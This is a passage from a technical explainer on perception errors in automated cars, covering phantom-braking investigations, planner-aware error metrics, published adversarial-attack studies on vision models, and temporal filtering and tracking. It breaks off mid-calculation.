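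How much an error matters depends partly on how easily people can undo it. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) studied an office assistant that looks for meeting requests in e-mails. They compared a version designed to avoid false alarms with one designed to avoid missed requests, and found that this choice strongly affected how accurate the assistant seemed and how willing people were to accept it. Contrary to the team's hypothesis, participants preferred the version with more false alarms. One likely reason is that ignoring an unwanted suggestion takes a second, while a missed meeting can be hard to recover. In a car, a false alarm may trigger the brakes, so the preference may not carry over.

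### Unneeded braking on public roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has investigated several cars that brake for no visible reason. Its files show how a regulator weighs frequency against harm, but they count complaints about whole vehicles, so they do not show how many incidents began with the recogniser detecting an object that was not there.

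The largest case concerned Tesla. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 with 354 complaints and no crashes (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). Drivers said that their cars slowed suddenly while cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance feature was on. By the time NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, or 37 per thousand cars, but still no crashes (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

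In a typical report, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most drivers ended the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. If a car loses 20 mph over three seconds, a car behind that holds its speed gets about 13 m closer. This fits Oboril and colleagues' calculation that at 130 km/h, one second of false emergency braking causes a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 m away.

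Tesla's data partly matched its switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. The company released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. These figures are a poor guide to the true error rate because nobody divided them by hours driven, and NHTSA notes that complaints rose around a recall, press coverage and the opening of the investigation. The agency closed the case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

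Honda's cases had far fewer reports than Tesla's but more harm. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers about 295,000 Insight and Passport cars and 475 reports, or 1.6 per thousand cars. Those reports include three crashes and eight injuries. If Tesla's reports had included crashes at the same rate, there would have been about 160 crashes. In another investigation of CR-V and Accord cars, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to unneeded emergency braking.

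Emergency braking is usually harsher than a slowdown by cruise control, which may explain much of the difference. People are also more likely to report a crash than a scare. The number of reports is a poor measure of harm unless the reports describe similar events.

NHTSA closed an investigation into a Tesla feature that moves the car by remote control because of "low incident occurrence and low incident severity", as Electrek reported. It has been stricter about errors tied to a particular condition. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, a driver-assistance feature, detects when poor visibility has impaired it and warns the driver. In March 2026 the regulator moved that investigation to a more advanced stage and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe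 Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles and includes procedures for testing false activation. The standard, as published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a steel trench plate of the kind that road crews lay over holes. A car can safely drive over the plate, but the metal may return a strong radar echo. A track test can show whether a car brakes for the plate, but not how often it will brake for nothing in 10,000 hours on ordinary roads.

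### Whether people notice the rate

If users care mainly about frequency, two systems with the same error rate should satisfy them equally. Padovani, Ferreira and Lelis (2019) tested a similar idea in *Be Inaccurate but Don't Be Indecisive*, using music instead of cars. Their program listens to people playing the storytelling game Dungeons & Dragons, classifies the mood of the story as happy, calm, agitated or suspenseful, and plays a matching song.

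The original version changed the song whenever its single classifier detected a new mood. The steadier version used four classifiers and changed the song only when all four agreed. Over nine recorded episodes, the original classified 64% of sentences correctly and the steadier version 65%. But the original's number of mood changes differed from the true number by an average of 40 per episode, compared with five for the steadier version. The steadier version's errors came mostly in unbroken stretches at the start of a scene, before all four classifiers agreed on the new mood, and it missed some short scenes entirely.

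Forty people then watched five short video excerpts with each version's music and chose the more suitable one. They preferred the steadier version 93 times and the original 48 times, with 59 ties.

| Excerpt | Correct: steadier | Correct: original | Preferred steadier | Preferred original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 86% | 57.5% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 32% | 42% | 35.0% | 37.5% |
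| 4 | 48% | 69% | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 32% | 39% | 47.5% | 22.5% |

In the second excerpt, most viewers preferred a version that was wrong throughout to one that was sometimes right but kept changing. In the third, the original's number of song changes was furthest from the true number, yet viewers were evenly split. Padovani and colleagues suggest that the steadier version's mistake did more harm there, because it played agitated music while a character was sneaking through an enemy's house.

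The study is limited because all but one of the participants were men, all had played the game, and they watched short clips instead of playing. The significance test also appears to treat the 200 answers as independent, although each person gave five.

The result is evidence against the claim that users care only about the share of wrong outputs. It better fits the claim that users count the events they notice, such as a sudden change of song or a jolt of the brakes. One long error may then feel like a single event. A viewer can put up with the wrong song for a minute, but a car that fails to report a stopped vehicle for a few seconds may hit it. Comfort and safety can also conflict on the road, since several brief ghosts may annoy a passenger more than one long ghost, while the long one is more likely to cause a rear-end collision.

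The timing of errors also affects trust. Padovani and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Sanchez, in which people trusted an automated aid significantly less if its errors came in the second half of a simulated task than if they came in the first. They also cite a 2012 experiment by Desai and colleagues, in which people switched a robot to manual control more often when its errors came in the middle of a task. Neither experiment tested drivers in ordinary traffic, where errors have much more serious consequences.

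Some drivers also know where their car will go wrong. vindecoder.site's *2021 Honda Accord Complaint* (2026) reproduces one unverified complaint from an owner whose car brakes suddenly in the dark shadows under two bridges in town. The owner writes that the car behind almost hit the Accord at one of them. An average error rate for all Accords would be of little use to this driver, who meets the error at the same two places and can at least take another road.

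## Where errors fall, and when that matters

The Accord owner's two bridges show errors clustering in certain places. If errors cluster in risky situations, an average error rate understates the harm they do. The location of an error can mean at least three things: a place around the vehicle, such as the lane ahead; a kind of scene or object, such as fog or trucks; or a point in the space of possible inputs, meaning one exact set of pixel values. An average rate may be a good guide in one of these senses but not in another.

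### Place around the vehicle

When the car is driving at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead, a sideways error of 5 m in the vehicle's estimated position, about 3% of the distance, determines whether the car must brake. The same error along the road hardly matters, because the steady deceleration needed to stop from speed v within distance d is v²/(2d). If the recogniser places the vehicle 5 m too far away, the planner calculates 900/310, or 2.9 m/s², instead of 3 m/s².

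The same 5 m error along the road can matter a great deal close to the car. At 30 km/h, stopping within 10 m requires braking at 3.5 m/s², but stopping within 5 m requires 6.9 m/s², which is emergency braking. The effect of a position error therefore depends on its direction, the distance to the object and the car's speed, as well as its size.

The usual benchmark scores mostly ignore where errors fall and when that matters. Mean average precision is high when a detector finds many of the real objects and makes few false detections. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that mean average precision penalises a false detection directly in front of the car about as much as one 30 m behind it.

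They propose measuring how much the errors change the plan. They trained a network on recorded traffic to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given the map and the objects around it. The network runs once with the real objects and once with the reported ones, and each run gives a probability for every 30 cm square of road. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero if perception is perfect.

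Suppose the car can only stop or carry on, and that, given the real objects, it will stop with probability 0.9 and carry on with probability 0.1. If missing a pedestrian reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If missing a parked car changes them only to 0.89 and 0.11, the divergence is about 0.0005. Each error is a single missed object, but the first scores more than 3,000 times as high as the second.

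Philion and colleagues then picked scenes in which their score and the standard ones disagreed about which mistakes were worse, and people agreed with their score 79% of the time. But the score depends on the accuracy of the network behind it, and the position that network predicted as most likely was on average 1.27 m from where the car actually went. The score also measures how much an error changes the car's plan, not how dangerous the change is, so an error that makes the car needlessly cautious can score as badly as one that makes it reckless.

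*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes planning-aware average precision, a metric that treats a detection as unsafe, and counts it as a miss, if it places the object too far away by more than a set margin. With a margin of half a metre, a car at 20 m that the recogniser reports at 21 m counts as missed. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) also separates errors that matter for planning from those that don't, but uses geometry. It represents the scene as a point in an abstract space and the perception error as an arrow from the true point to the perceived one. The part of the arrow that lies in the direction in which the planner's preference between two actions changes is planning-critical, while the part at right angles to that direction doesn't affect the preference, however long it is.

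Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express the cost of an error in physical units and do not need a planner. If a car closes on an object at a speed Δv from a distance R, and its brakes act after a reaction time t, the braking it needs is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv × t)).

With the study's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car in the example must brake at 3.2 m/s² instead of 3. For a missed object, the study also accounts for the object's acceleration and records the hardest braking that would have been needed at any moment while it was missing. For a ghost, it multiplies the duration by the average braking the ghost would require. In one scene, a ghost that lasted 12 seconds and required 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while one that lasted 1.5 seconds and required 6.4 m/s² scored 9.5 m/s. A driver following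 close behind might well consider the shorter one worse. The ghost score is also not an actual loss of speed, since the worst case in the study reached 200 m/s.

The team applied these measures to three published detection systems on recorded drives. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion combines lidar with cameras. The table shows results for cars in the nuScenes dataset. An error that lasts several frames is counted once. A miss is critical if it would have required braking of at least 4 m/s², and a ghost is critical if it scores at least 2.5 m/s.

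| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | Ghost cars | Critical ghosts | Total ghost score (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 21% | 36,239 | 13% | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 21% | 40,172 | 9% | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 24% | 3,440 | 13% | 4,723 |

CenterPoint produced 11% more ghosts than AB3DMOT but a third less needless braking, because its ghosts were briefer or less in the way. A buyer who compared only the counts would choose the wrong system. BEVFusion had less than a tenth as many ghosts as either lidar system, so the count alone was enough to rank it correctly. On another dataset, Argoverse 2, CenterPoint had nearly twice as many ghost cars as AB3DMOT and more than twice the needless braking. Where the ghosts appeared and how long they lasted changed the ranking only when the ghost rates were close.

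Across both datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher, because the calculation doesn't account for lanes and includes any object that could conceivably reach the vehicle. In nuScenes, about 90% of the critical missed cars were outside the vehicle's path, half of them by more than 20 m. Roughly 2% of all missed cars were both critical and in its path, although a crossing car can be dangerous before it enters the path.

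*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that ordinary detection scores predicted driving better than a planning-aware score, which is surprising given the above. It compared the scores of different detectors with how well a planner drove when it relied on them. A planner-centric measure, based on how far the planned path shifted, had a correlation of 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. Mean average precision did clearly better, and the nuScenes detection score, which gives half its weight to mean average precision and half to the accuracy of the boxes, did best. Although the result comes from one planner and a fairly simple driving score, it is good evidence that the detector with the higher average accuracy is usually the better one to drive with. A likely reason is that detectors that make fewer errors overall also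 make fewer in front of the car.

Even so, a high score does not guarantee safe driving. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) fed two planners simulated detections in five traffic scenarios. They first modelled the typical errors of BEVFusion and adjusted their system until 100 random draws from that model caused no collision in any scenario. They then used a program to search for sets of errors that scored as well as possible but still led to a failure, and it found some in every scenario. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the car failed with a single missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of 6 cm, for a nuScenes detection score of 0.98 out of 1. Most of the failures had scores above the 99th percentile of the real detector's scores. The errors occurred when the car was close to another vehicle.

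These failures were also isolated. When the team changed the errors slightly at random, most of the failures disappeared, which fits the lack of collisions in the hundred random draws. But those draws are weak evidence of safety, because the team chose the settings to pass them. Even an untuned system with no collisions in 100 runs could still collide in up to about 3% of runs. Sadeghi and colleagues say they cannot calculate the total probability of such failures, and so cannot show that it is below a given safety limit.

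### Kinds of object and scene

An average over all objects mostly reflects the common ones. In Kaul and colleagues' tests on Argoverse 2, BEVFusion found 56% of cars and 30% of trucks. If nine in ten vehicles are cars and the rest are trucks, it finds 53% of vehicles overall, which is close to its figure for cars and hides the fact that it misses seven trucks in ten. On a road to a port where six in ten vehicles are trucks, the same system would find only 40%.

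The missed trucks were also more often critical than the missed cars, 30% against 21% on Argoverse 2 and 32% against 24% on nuScenes. Misses are therefore more common where they are more often critical, so the average miss rate understates the harm. Part of the gap between cars and trucks may come from the scoring, since a report counts only if its centre is within 2 m of the real object's centre, and the centre of a long truck is harder to place. The benchmark records a truck reported 2.1 m out of position as missed, though a planner could probably cope with that error.

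Errors on rare kinds of object are harder to notice. If one object in 100,000 is a chain across a driveway and the recogniser misses every chain, its overall miss rate rises by a thousandth of a percentage point. A test set of 100,000 objects would contain one chain on average, and would have a 37% chance of containing none. Testers can find such a weakness only by collecting chains on purpose. If the recogniser detected every chain in a test of about 300, they could be 95% confident that its miss rate for chains is below 1%.

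A real case close to this example occurred in May 2025, when Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless cars because they could run into gates, chains and similar barriers. The cars had already had a number of such collisions at low speed, none with injuries. A recall concerns the whole vehicle, so it does not establish whether the recogniser missed the barriers or the planner misjudged them. The regulator and the company still treated the cluster of similar failures as a defect in its own right, as NHTSA is also doing with Tesla's system in poor visibility.

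Clusters like this are worse than scattered errors in that they are more likely to recur. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so if one car fails to avoid a chain, the next car will probably fail to avoid it too, as will the same car the next day.

Once someone has identified the cluster, though, engineers can deal with it in ways that aren't possible for scattered errors. They can collect examples and retrain the recogniser, mark known barriers on the map, or keep the cars away from certain roads.

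An average error rate is enough if the rates for different kinds of object are similar. It is also enough if the test has the same mix of objects as the road and no kind is much more dangerous to miss than the others. Separate rates are needed when the mix can shift or when missing a rare kind of object can kill someone, and both are normal in driving.

### Points in the space of possible inputs

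A camera image made of six million numbers can be treated as one point in a space of six million dimensions, and the recogniser is wrong at some points in that space. The locations of those points matter to an attacker who can choose the inputs, but not to a passenger. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use "adversarial example" to mean any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not a person could see the change.

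Gilmer and colleagues are sceptical of the best-known case, a stop sign with alterations too small for people to notice. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Wind also knocks signs over, some junctions are missing signs, and shops sell T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. No recogniser finds every ordinary stop sign either. Designers must therefore build cars that stay safe when stop-sign detection fails, which also gives some protection against deliberate attacks. Gilmer and colleagues add that many published defences against subtle alterations increase errors on unaltered images, which is a bad trade-off if subtle alterations are rare.

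The argument is strong for a single sign, but it covers only failures that resemble ordinary ones. A car may be safe because it rarely misses a sign, or because it usually detects the sign in another frame. It may no longer be safe if someone can cause misses at will.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, gives a different view in it. He argues that in ordinary use, the frequency of errors on typical inputs matters most. For security, it also matters whether errors are easy to find, whether they repeat reliably, and whether an error found in one model also occurs in others. An error that occupies a vanishingly small part of the input space can still be a serious weakness if an attacker can predict where it is. He suggests choosing models according to the conditions in which they will actually be used, including how often an attacker is present.

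Deciding whether to use a defence can be a simple calculation. In an invented example, a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs from 4% to 8% and lowers it on attacked inputs from 95% to 55%. It adds 4 points of error on ordinary inputs and removes 40 on attacked ones, so it lowers the overall error rate only if attackers supply more than 4/(4 + 40), or about 9%, of the inputs. In a published comparison that the paper reproduces, attackers had to be present at least 7.1% of the time before a defended image classifier was worth using. Hardly any road sign is attacked that often. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker would choose to cause the harmful ones.

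### Why a low error rate still leaves errors nearby

One might hope to push the error rate so low that an attacker has nothing to find. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show why this works only very slowly. Take an image that the model classifies correctly and add random noise to every number in it, with a standard deviation of σ. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. If the model is linear, so that a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

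d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the number of standard deviations below the mean that cuts off a share μ of a bell curve. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so noise of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.23.

Ford and colleagues compare this distance with the size of the noise. In small colour images made of 3,072 numbers, noise of 0.1 per number moves the image about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5. The nearest error is less than a twentieth of that distance away. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, so it typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into that one direction.

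Lower error rates move the nearest error away, but not by much. With the noise still at 0.1, the formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Passengers would notice if the error rate were ten million times lower, but an attacker would then have to change the image only two to three times as much as before.

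Ford and colleagues measured several image classifiers and found that most results lay close to the formula, even though neural networks are not linear. A related theorem shows that, for any model with a given error rate in noise, the nearest error to a typical noisy image is no farther away than it would be with a flat boundary. The error rate in noise therefore limits how far away the nearest errors can be, so rate and location are not fully independent in this space.

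Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, give an extreme case. They trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. A deliberate search still found errors, on average only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Spheres are much simpler than street scenes, and a network with a better-suited design had no errors when it was given enough data. Still, the experiment shows that even a very long clean record on random tests is almost no evidence of how a network will perform against an opponent who searches for errors.

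All these distances measure direct changes to pixel values. An attacker at the roadside can change pixels only indirectly, for example with paint, and distance, weather and the car's movement also alter the image. Experiments are needed to show whether attacks still work under these conditions.

### Altered signs, filters and several sensors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that adversarial examples are mostly not a concern for these vehicles. A moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles, and the altered signs they tested fooled the recogniser from only some of them. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues replied the same year, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, with signs that a classifier misread in most of the frames filmed from a moving car. Lu's team answered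 that a classifier receives an image already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene. They reported that two standard detectors still recognised those stop signs. Later studies fooled detectors as well. Gilmer and colleagues remark that the signs used by Evtimov and Eykholt's team were far from subtle.

Each side was right about what it had tested. Lu's objection ruled out alterations that work from only one viewpoint, and it is still fair to require that any attack work throughout an approach. But the objection did not show that attacks meeting this requirement are impossible.

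More recent work tests attacks on complete driving systems. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that earlier attacks on stop-sign detection fooled the detector but did not make a simulated car run the sign. Attacks designed for the whole vehicle often did. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) tested published attacks on sign recognition in cars on sale. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but few worked on other models, and the overall success rate was much lower than the original papers suggested. This is probably in part because many commercial systems store a sign once they have read it, so an attack meant to hide the sign must work from the moment it becomes legible. Storing signs could also make a false sign more troublesome, because one wrong reading would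 persist.

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, compared random disturbances with disturbances timed to the traffic situation. They ran the Apollo driving software in a simulator and altered its camera data so that it misjudged the paths of other road users. The disturbances were small enough to pass as ordinary sensor noise. When their targets, timing and durations were random, none of 131 runs ended in an accident and three led to emergency braking. With timed disturbances, 299 of 568 runs (52.6%) ended in an accident.

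In the random runs, the noisy-sensor approach worked as intended. Apollo smooths detections over time and combines the camera with lidar, and Jha and colleagues note that this masks most disturbances that affect only the recogniser. But the smoothing assumes that errors average out to zero, and an attacker can push them all in the same direction just when the gap is short. Zero accidents in 131 runs is also consistent with a true accident rate of up to about 2%. The experiment assumes an intruder who has access to the car's camera feed and knows its software, which makes the attack much harder to set up than one that needs only paint.

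In the same tests, the timed disturbances succeeded in 84.1% of runs with pedestrians and 31.7% of runs with vehicles. They also needed less than a third as many consecutive frames to cause an accident with a pedestrian as with a vehicle. Even without the attack, Apollo's perception was less robust for pedestrians, and ordinary errors with them were already a problem.

A second sensor helps if the attacker can disturb only one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared networks that use a camera, lidar or both, on 202 scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Without any attack, the best combined network had a mean average precision of 0.361, against 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. The combined networks were usually also more robust when the team disturbed only one input.

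Training the networks on attacked examples, the standard defence, helped much less. When the examples contained attacks on the whole camera image, the best combined network's score on undisturbed scenes fell from 0.361 to 0.200, and the network became less robust to all but the strongest camera attacks. Training against attacks on one sensor could also make a network less robust to attacks on the other. Training against attacks on both sensors at once avoided some of these side effects but made the networks only slightly more robust.

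## Filtering over time: votes, running probabilities and tracks

In Jha and colleagues' tests, random camera disturbances caused no accidents, partly because Apollo smooths its detections over time. Smoothing works because most driving situations change little from one frame to the next. If the automated car is closing at 10 m/s on a slower car 100 m ahead and misses it for one frame, the gap shrinks by only 1 m in that time, and the steady braking needed to match the slower car's speed rises from 0.500 to 0.505 m/s².

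The planner also replaces a poor choice based on one bad frame with a better one at its next decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave this effect out of their formal definition of adequate perception, so the definition is stricter than a comfortable ride requires.

One bad frame does harm mainly when the software acts on it immediately, for example by braking hard for an object that isn't there. The remedy is to base such decisions on several frames.

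### Voting over a window of frames

A window rule accepts a report only if it appears in at least k of the last n frames. If the report appears in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the probability that the rule accepts it is

P(accept) = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of n.

Take a 3-of-5 rule and a recogniser that misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. The rule misses her only if she appears in two, one or none of the five frames, which has a probability of

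10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or 0.86%.

If the recogniser reports a ghost in 1% of frames, the same formula with p = 0.01 gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that the ghost appears in at least three of the five frames and is accepted. Unlike a change in the score cut-off, the window rule reduces both error rates, because it uses more evidence.

The choice of k and n matters a great deal:

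| Rule | Pedestrian missed | Ghost accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 1 in a million |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 1 in 20 million |

A rule that requires every frame to agree is excellent against ghosts but misses more pedestrians than no rule at all.

At ten frames a second, a ghost rate of 1% means 360 ghost frames an hour in a single empty place. With the 3-of-5 rule, a new false acceptance occurs there about once every five hours. All these figures assume that an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next more likely, but with recognisers it often does.

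### The price in delay

A 3-of-5 rule can accept a pedestrian as early as the third frame. With a 10% miss rate, the rule has accepted her by the third frame in 73% of cases, by the fourth in 95% and by the fifth in 99%. It usually takes two frames longer than a rule that accepts a single report. At 30 m/s and ten frames a second, the vehicle travels 3 m per frame, so it usually travels 6 m further before the 3-of-5 rule accepts the pedestrian.

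If a stopped car is 100 m ahead, those 6 m raise the braking needed from 4.5 to 4.8 m/s². When there is barely enough room to stop, they can make the difference between stopping in time and crashing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 45 m to stop if it can brake at 10 m/s². If an obstacle first comes into view at 48 m, a car that brakes at once stops 3 m short of it, but one that waits two frames has only 42 m left and hits it at about 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h.

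A fixed rule therefore does not suit all distances well. A designer can require three reports of a distant object and accept one report of a near one, but this causes more false alarms close to the car.

Window rules are also slow to remove objects. If the detector reports a pedestrian in five frames in a row and she then leaves the road, she still passes the 3-of-5 rule for two more frames.

A higher frame rate reduces the distance travelled between frames, to 1.5 m at twenty frames a second. But frames closer together in time look more alike, so each one adds less new evidence.

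### Running probabilities

A window rule gives three reports in five frames the same weight however often the recogniser reports objects that aren't there. A running probability instead repeats the odds calculation at every frame, using the recogniser's measured error rates.

In the earlier example, with a 90% detection rate and a 5% ghost rate, each report multiplied the odds by 18. From a prior of 1%, a run of reports gives:

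| Reports in a row | Odds | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 18 : 99 | 15% |
| 2 | 324 : 99 | 77% |
| 3 | 5,832 : 99 | 98% |
| 4 | 104,976 : 99 | 99.9% |

Each frame without a report multiplies the odds that the object is real by about 0.105. Three reports in five frames satisfy the 3-of-5 rule, but here they give a probability of only 39%. If the ghost rate were 1% instead of 5%, the same five frames would give 98.7%.

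The delay now also depends on the situation. Suppose the planner needs a probability of 95% before it brakes firmly. Reaching that takes three reports from a prior of 1%, but only two at a marked crossing with a prior of 10%, where two reports give 97%. If the ghost rate is 1%, two reports are also enough from the 1% prior. A recogniser with fewer ghosts causes fewer false alarms and also lets the car brake earlier.

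Plain multiplication is correct only for a fact that does not change. After a patch of road has been empty for ten seconds, with no reports in 100 frames, the odds of a pedestrian there have fallen to about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If someone then steps onto it, the recogniser must report her in 80 consecutive frames, which takes eight seconds, before the odds are even again. Similarly, if a pedestrian stands at the kerb for a long time and then leaves, the car will continue to treat her as present well after she has gone.

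A cap prevents this build-up. If the software keeps the probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, three reports are always enough to raise it above one half, and four silent frames are always enough to lower it below that. The cap also limits the damage when the software treats many nearly identical frames as separate evidence.

Forgetting addresses the cause more directly, by allowing for change between frames. If p is the probability that a pedestrian is present, the prior for the next frame is

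p × (1 − chance of leaving) + (1 − p) × chance of arriving.

With a 2% chance of leaving and a 0.1% chance of arriving per frame, this prior always stays between 0.1% and 98%. The forgetting step therefore caps the prior by itself, with limits based on how people move rather than chosen arbitrarily.

Autoware's tracker uses both devices. A code comparison published by CodeScene (2026), a code-analysis service, includes a function that reduces the probability that an object exists with a fixed half-life, but never below 0.1%. In August 2025 the developers lengthened the half-life from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to reduce lost tracks. An object at 90% now falls to 59% after 0.3 seconds of decay, instead of 45%. When a detection matches a track, the same code raises the probability using assumed chances of true and false detections, much as in the odds calculation.

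With the new half-life, a probability of 90% falls to 78% in 0.1 seconds, whereas one frame without a detection in the worked example would reduce it to 49%. The slower decay suits a recogniser that tends to miss the same object several times in a row, but it also makes ghosts last longer.

### Predicting, matching and updating a track

Voting and multiplying both require grouping reports by object. This is simple for a fixed patch of road, but pedestrians and cars move between frames, so a tracker repeats its cycle of predicting, matching and correcting at each new frame. The automated car also moves, so in the design notes for Autoware.Auto, a related open-source project, the cycle begins by converting existing tracks to the latest coordinate frame.

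The Kalman filter is the standard tool for prediction and correction. For each track, it stores an estimate of position and speed, and the uncertainty of that estimate. Suppose it estimates that a car ahead is 50 m past a landmark and moving at 20 m/s. It predicts that the car will be 52 m past the landmark 0.1 seconds later. This prediction is more uncertain than the original estimate because the estimated speed may be wrong or the driver may brake.

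When a detection arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position), with K = P / (P + R).

P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error), and R is the variance of the measurement. If the prediction is typically wrong by 0.5 m and the detector by 1 m, K is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A detection at 53 m then moves the estimate from 52 m to 52.2 m. The new estimate has a typical error of 0.45 m, which is smaller than that of the prediction or the detection.

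The filter also corrects the speed, because a car that is further along than predicted has probably been going faster than estimated. The size of the correction depends on the covariance, which measures how strongly errors in predicted position and speed go together. If the speed was uncertain by 2 m/s and its error was unrelated to the position error before the prediction, the covariance after 0.1 seconds is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. Dividing this by P + R gives 0.32, so the 1 m difference between the measured and predicted positions raises the estimated speed from 20 to about 20.3 m/s.

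A filter with such small weights gives smooth estimates but responds slowly to changes. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the weights stay the same, the car loses 6 m/s in the first second, but the filter's estimate falls by only about 2 m/s. With larger weights, the filter would follow the braking sooner but let through more of the detector's noise. Engineers adjust this balance by setting the filter's parameters for how noisy the detector is and how abruptly objects may change speed.

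*Bayesian Approximation-Based Trajectory* is one of several recent attempts to avoid a fixed balance. 

The 2025 paper argues that fixed noise settings adapt poorly to sudden manoeuvres. It describes a radar tracker in which a neural network predicts each object's motion and estimates its own uncertainty. On a dataset that includes bad weather, this tracker scored 5.7% higher on a standard measure of tracking accuracy than methods with conventional motion models and fixed noise settings.

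Before the filter can correct a track, the software has to choose a detection for it. Matching the closest pair first can leave another track with a poor match. Suppose track A is 1.0 m from detection 1 and 1.5 m from detection 2, while track B is 1.2 m from detection 1 and 4.0 m from detection 2. Pairing A with 1 leaves B with detection 2, for a total distance of 5.0 m. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives a total of 2.7 m. Trackers therefore look for the best overall assignment and reject pairs that are too far apart to be plausible.

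Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes an older version of the system, which finds this assignment with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems. Its measure of distance includes position, direction of movement, box size and the number of lidar points. The filter also gives more weight to a good match than to a poor one.

Apollo chooses its speed measurement from several candidates, such as the movement of the box's centre or corners. According to the documentation, the candidates are much less likely to all fail together than one is to fail alone. This is only partly convincing, because the candidates come from the same detected object, and a badly placed box can make them all inaccurate.

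### Smoothing the class

A track also lets the software correct an object's class when it wrongly changes between frames. Apollo looks for the most probable sequence of classes over the track's whole history, using the network's class probabilities and the chance that an object's class changes from one frame to the next. Its developers learned those chances from many recorded tracks. They also use a learned confusion matrix to correct the network's probabilities.

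Suppose the network gives "cyclist" probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8 in three frames, and "pedestrian" the rest. Taken singly, the middle frame would turn the cyclist into a pedestrian for a tenth of a second. If the class stays the same between frames with probability 0.95, the sequence of three cyclists scores

0.8 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.231.

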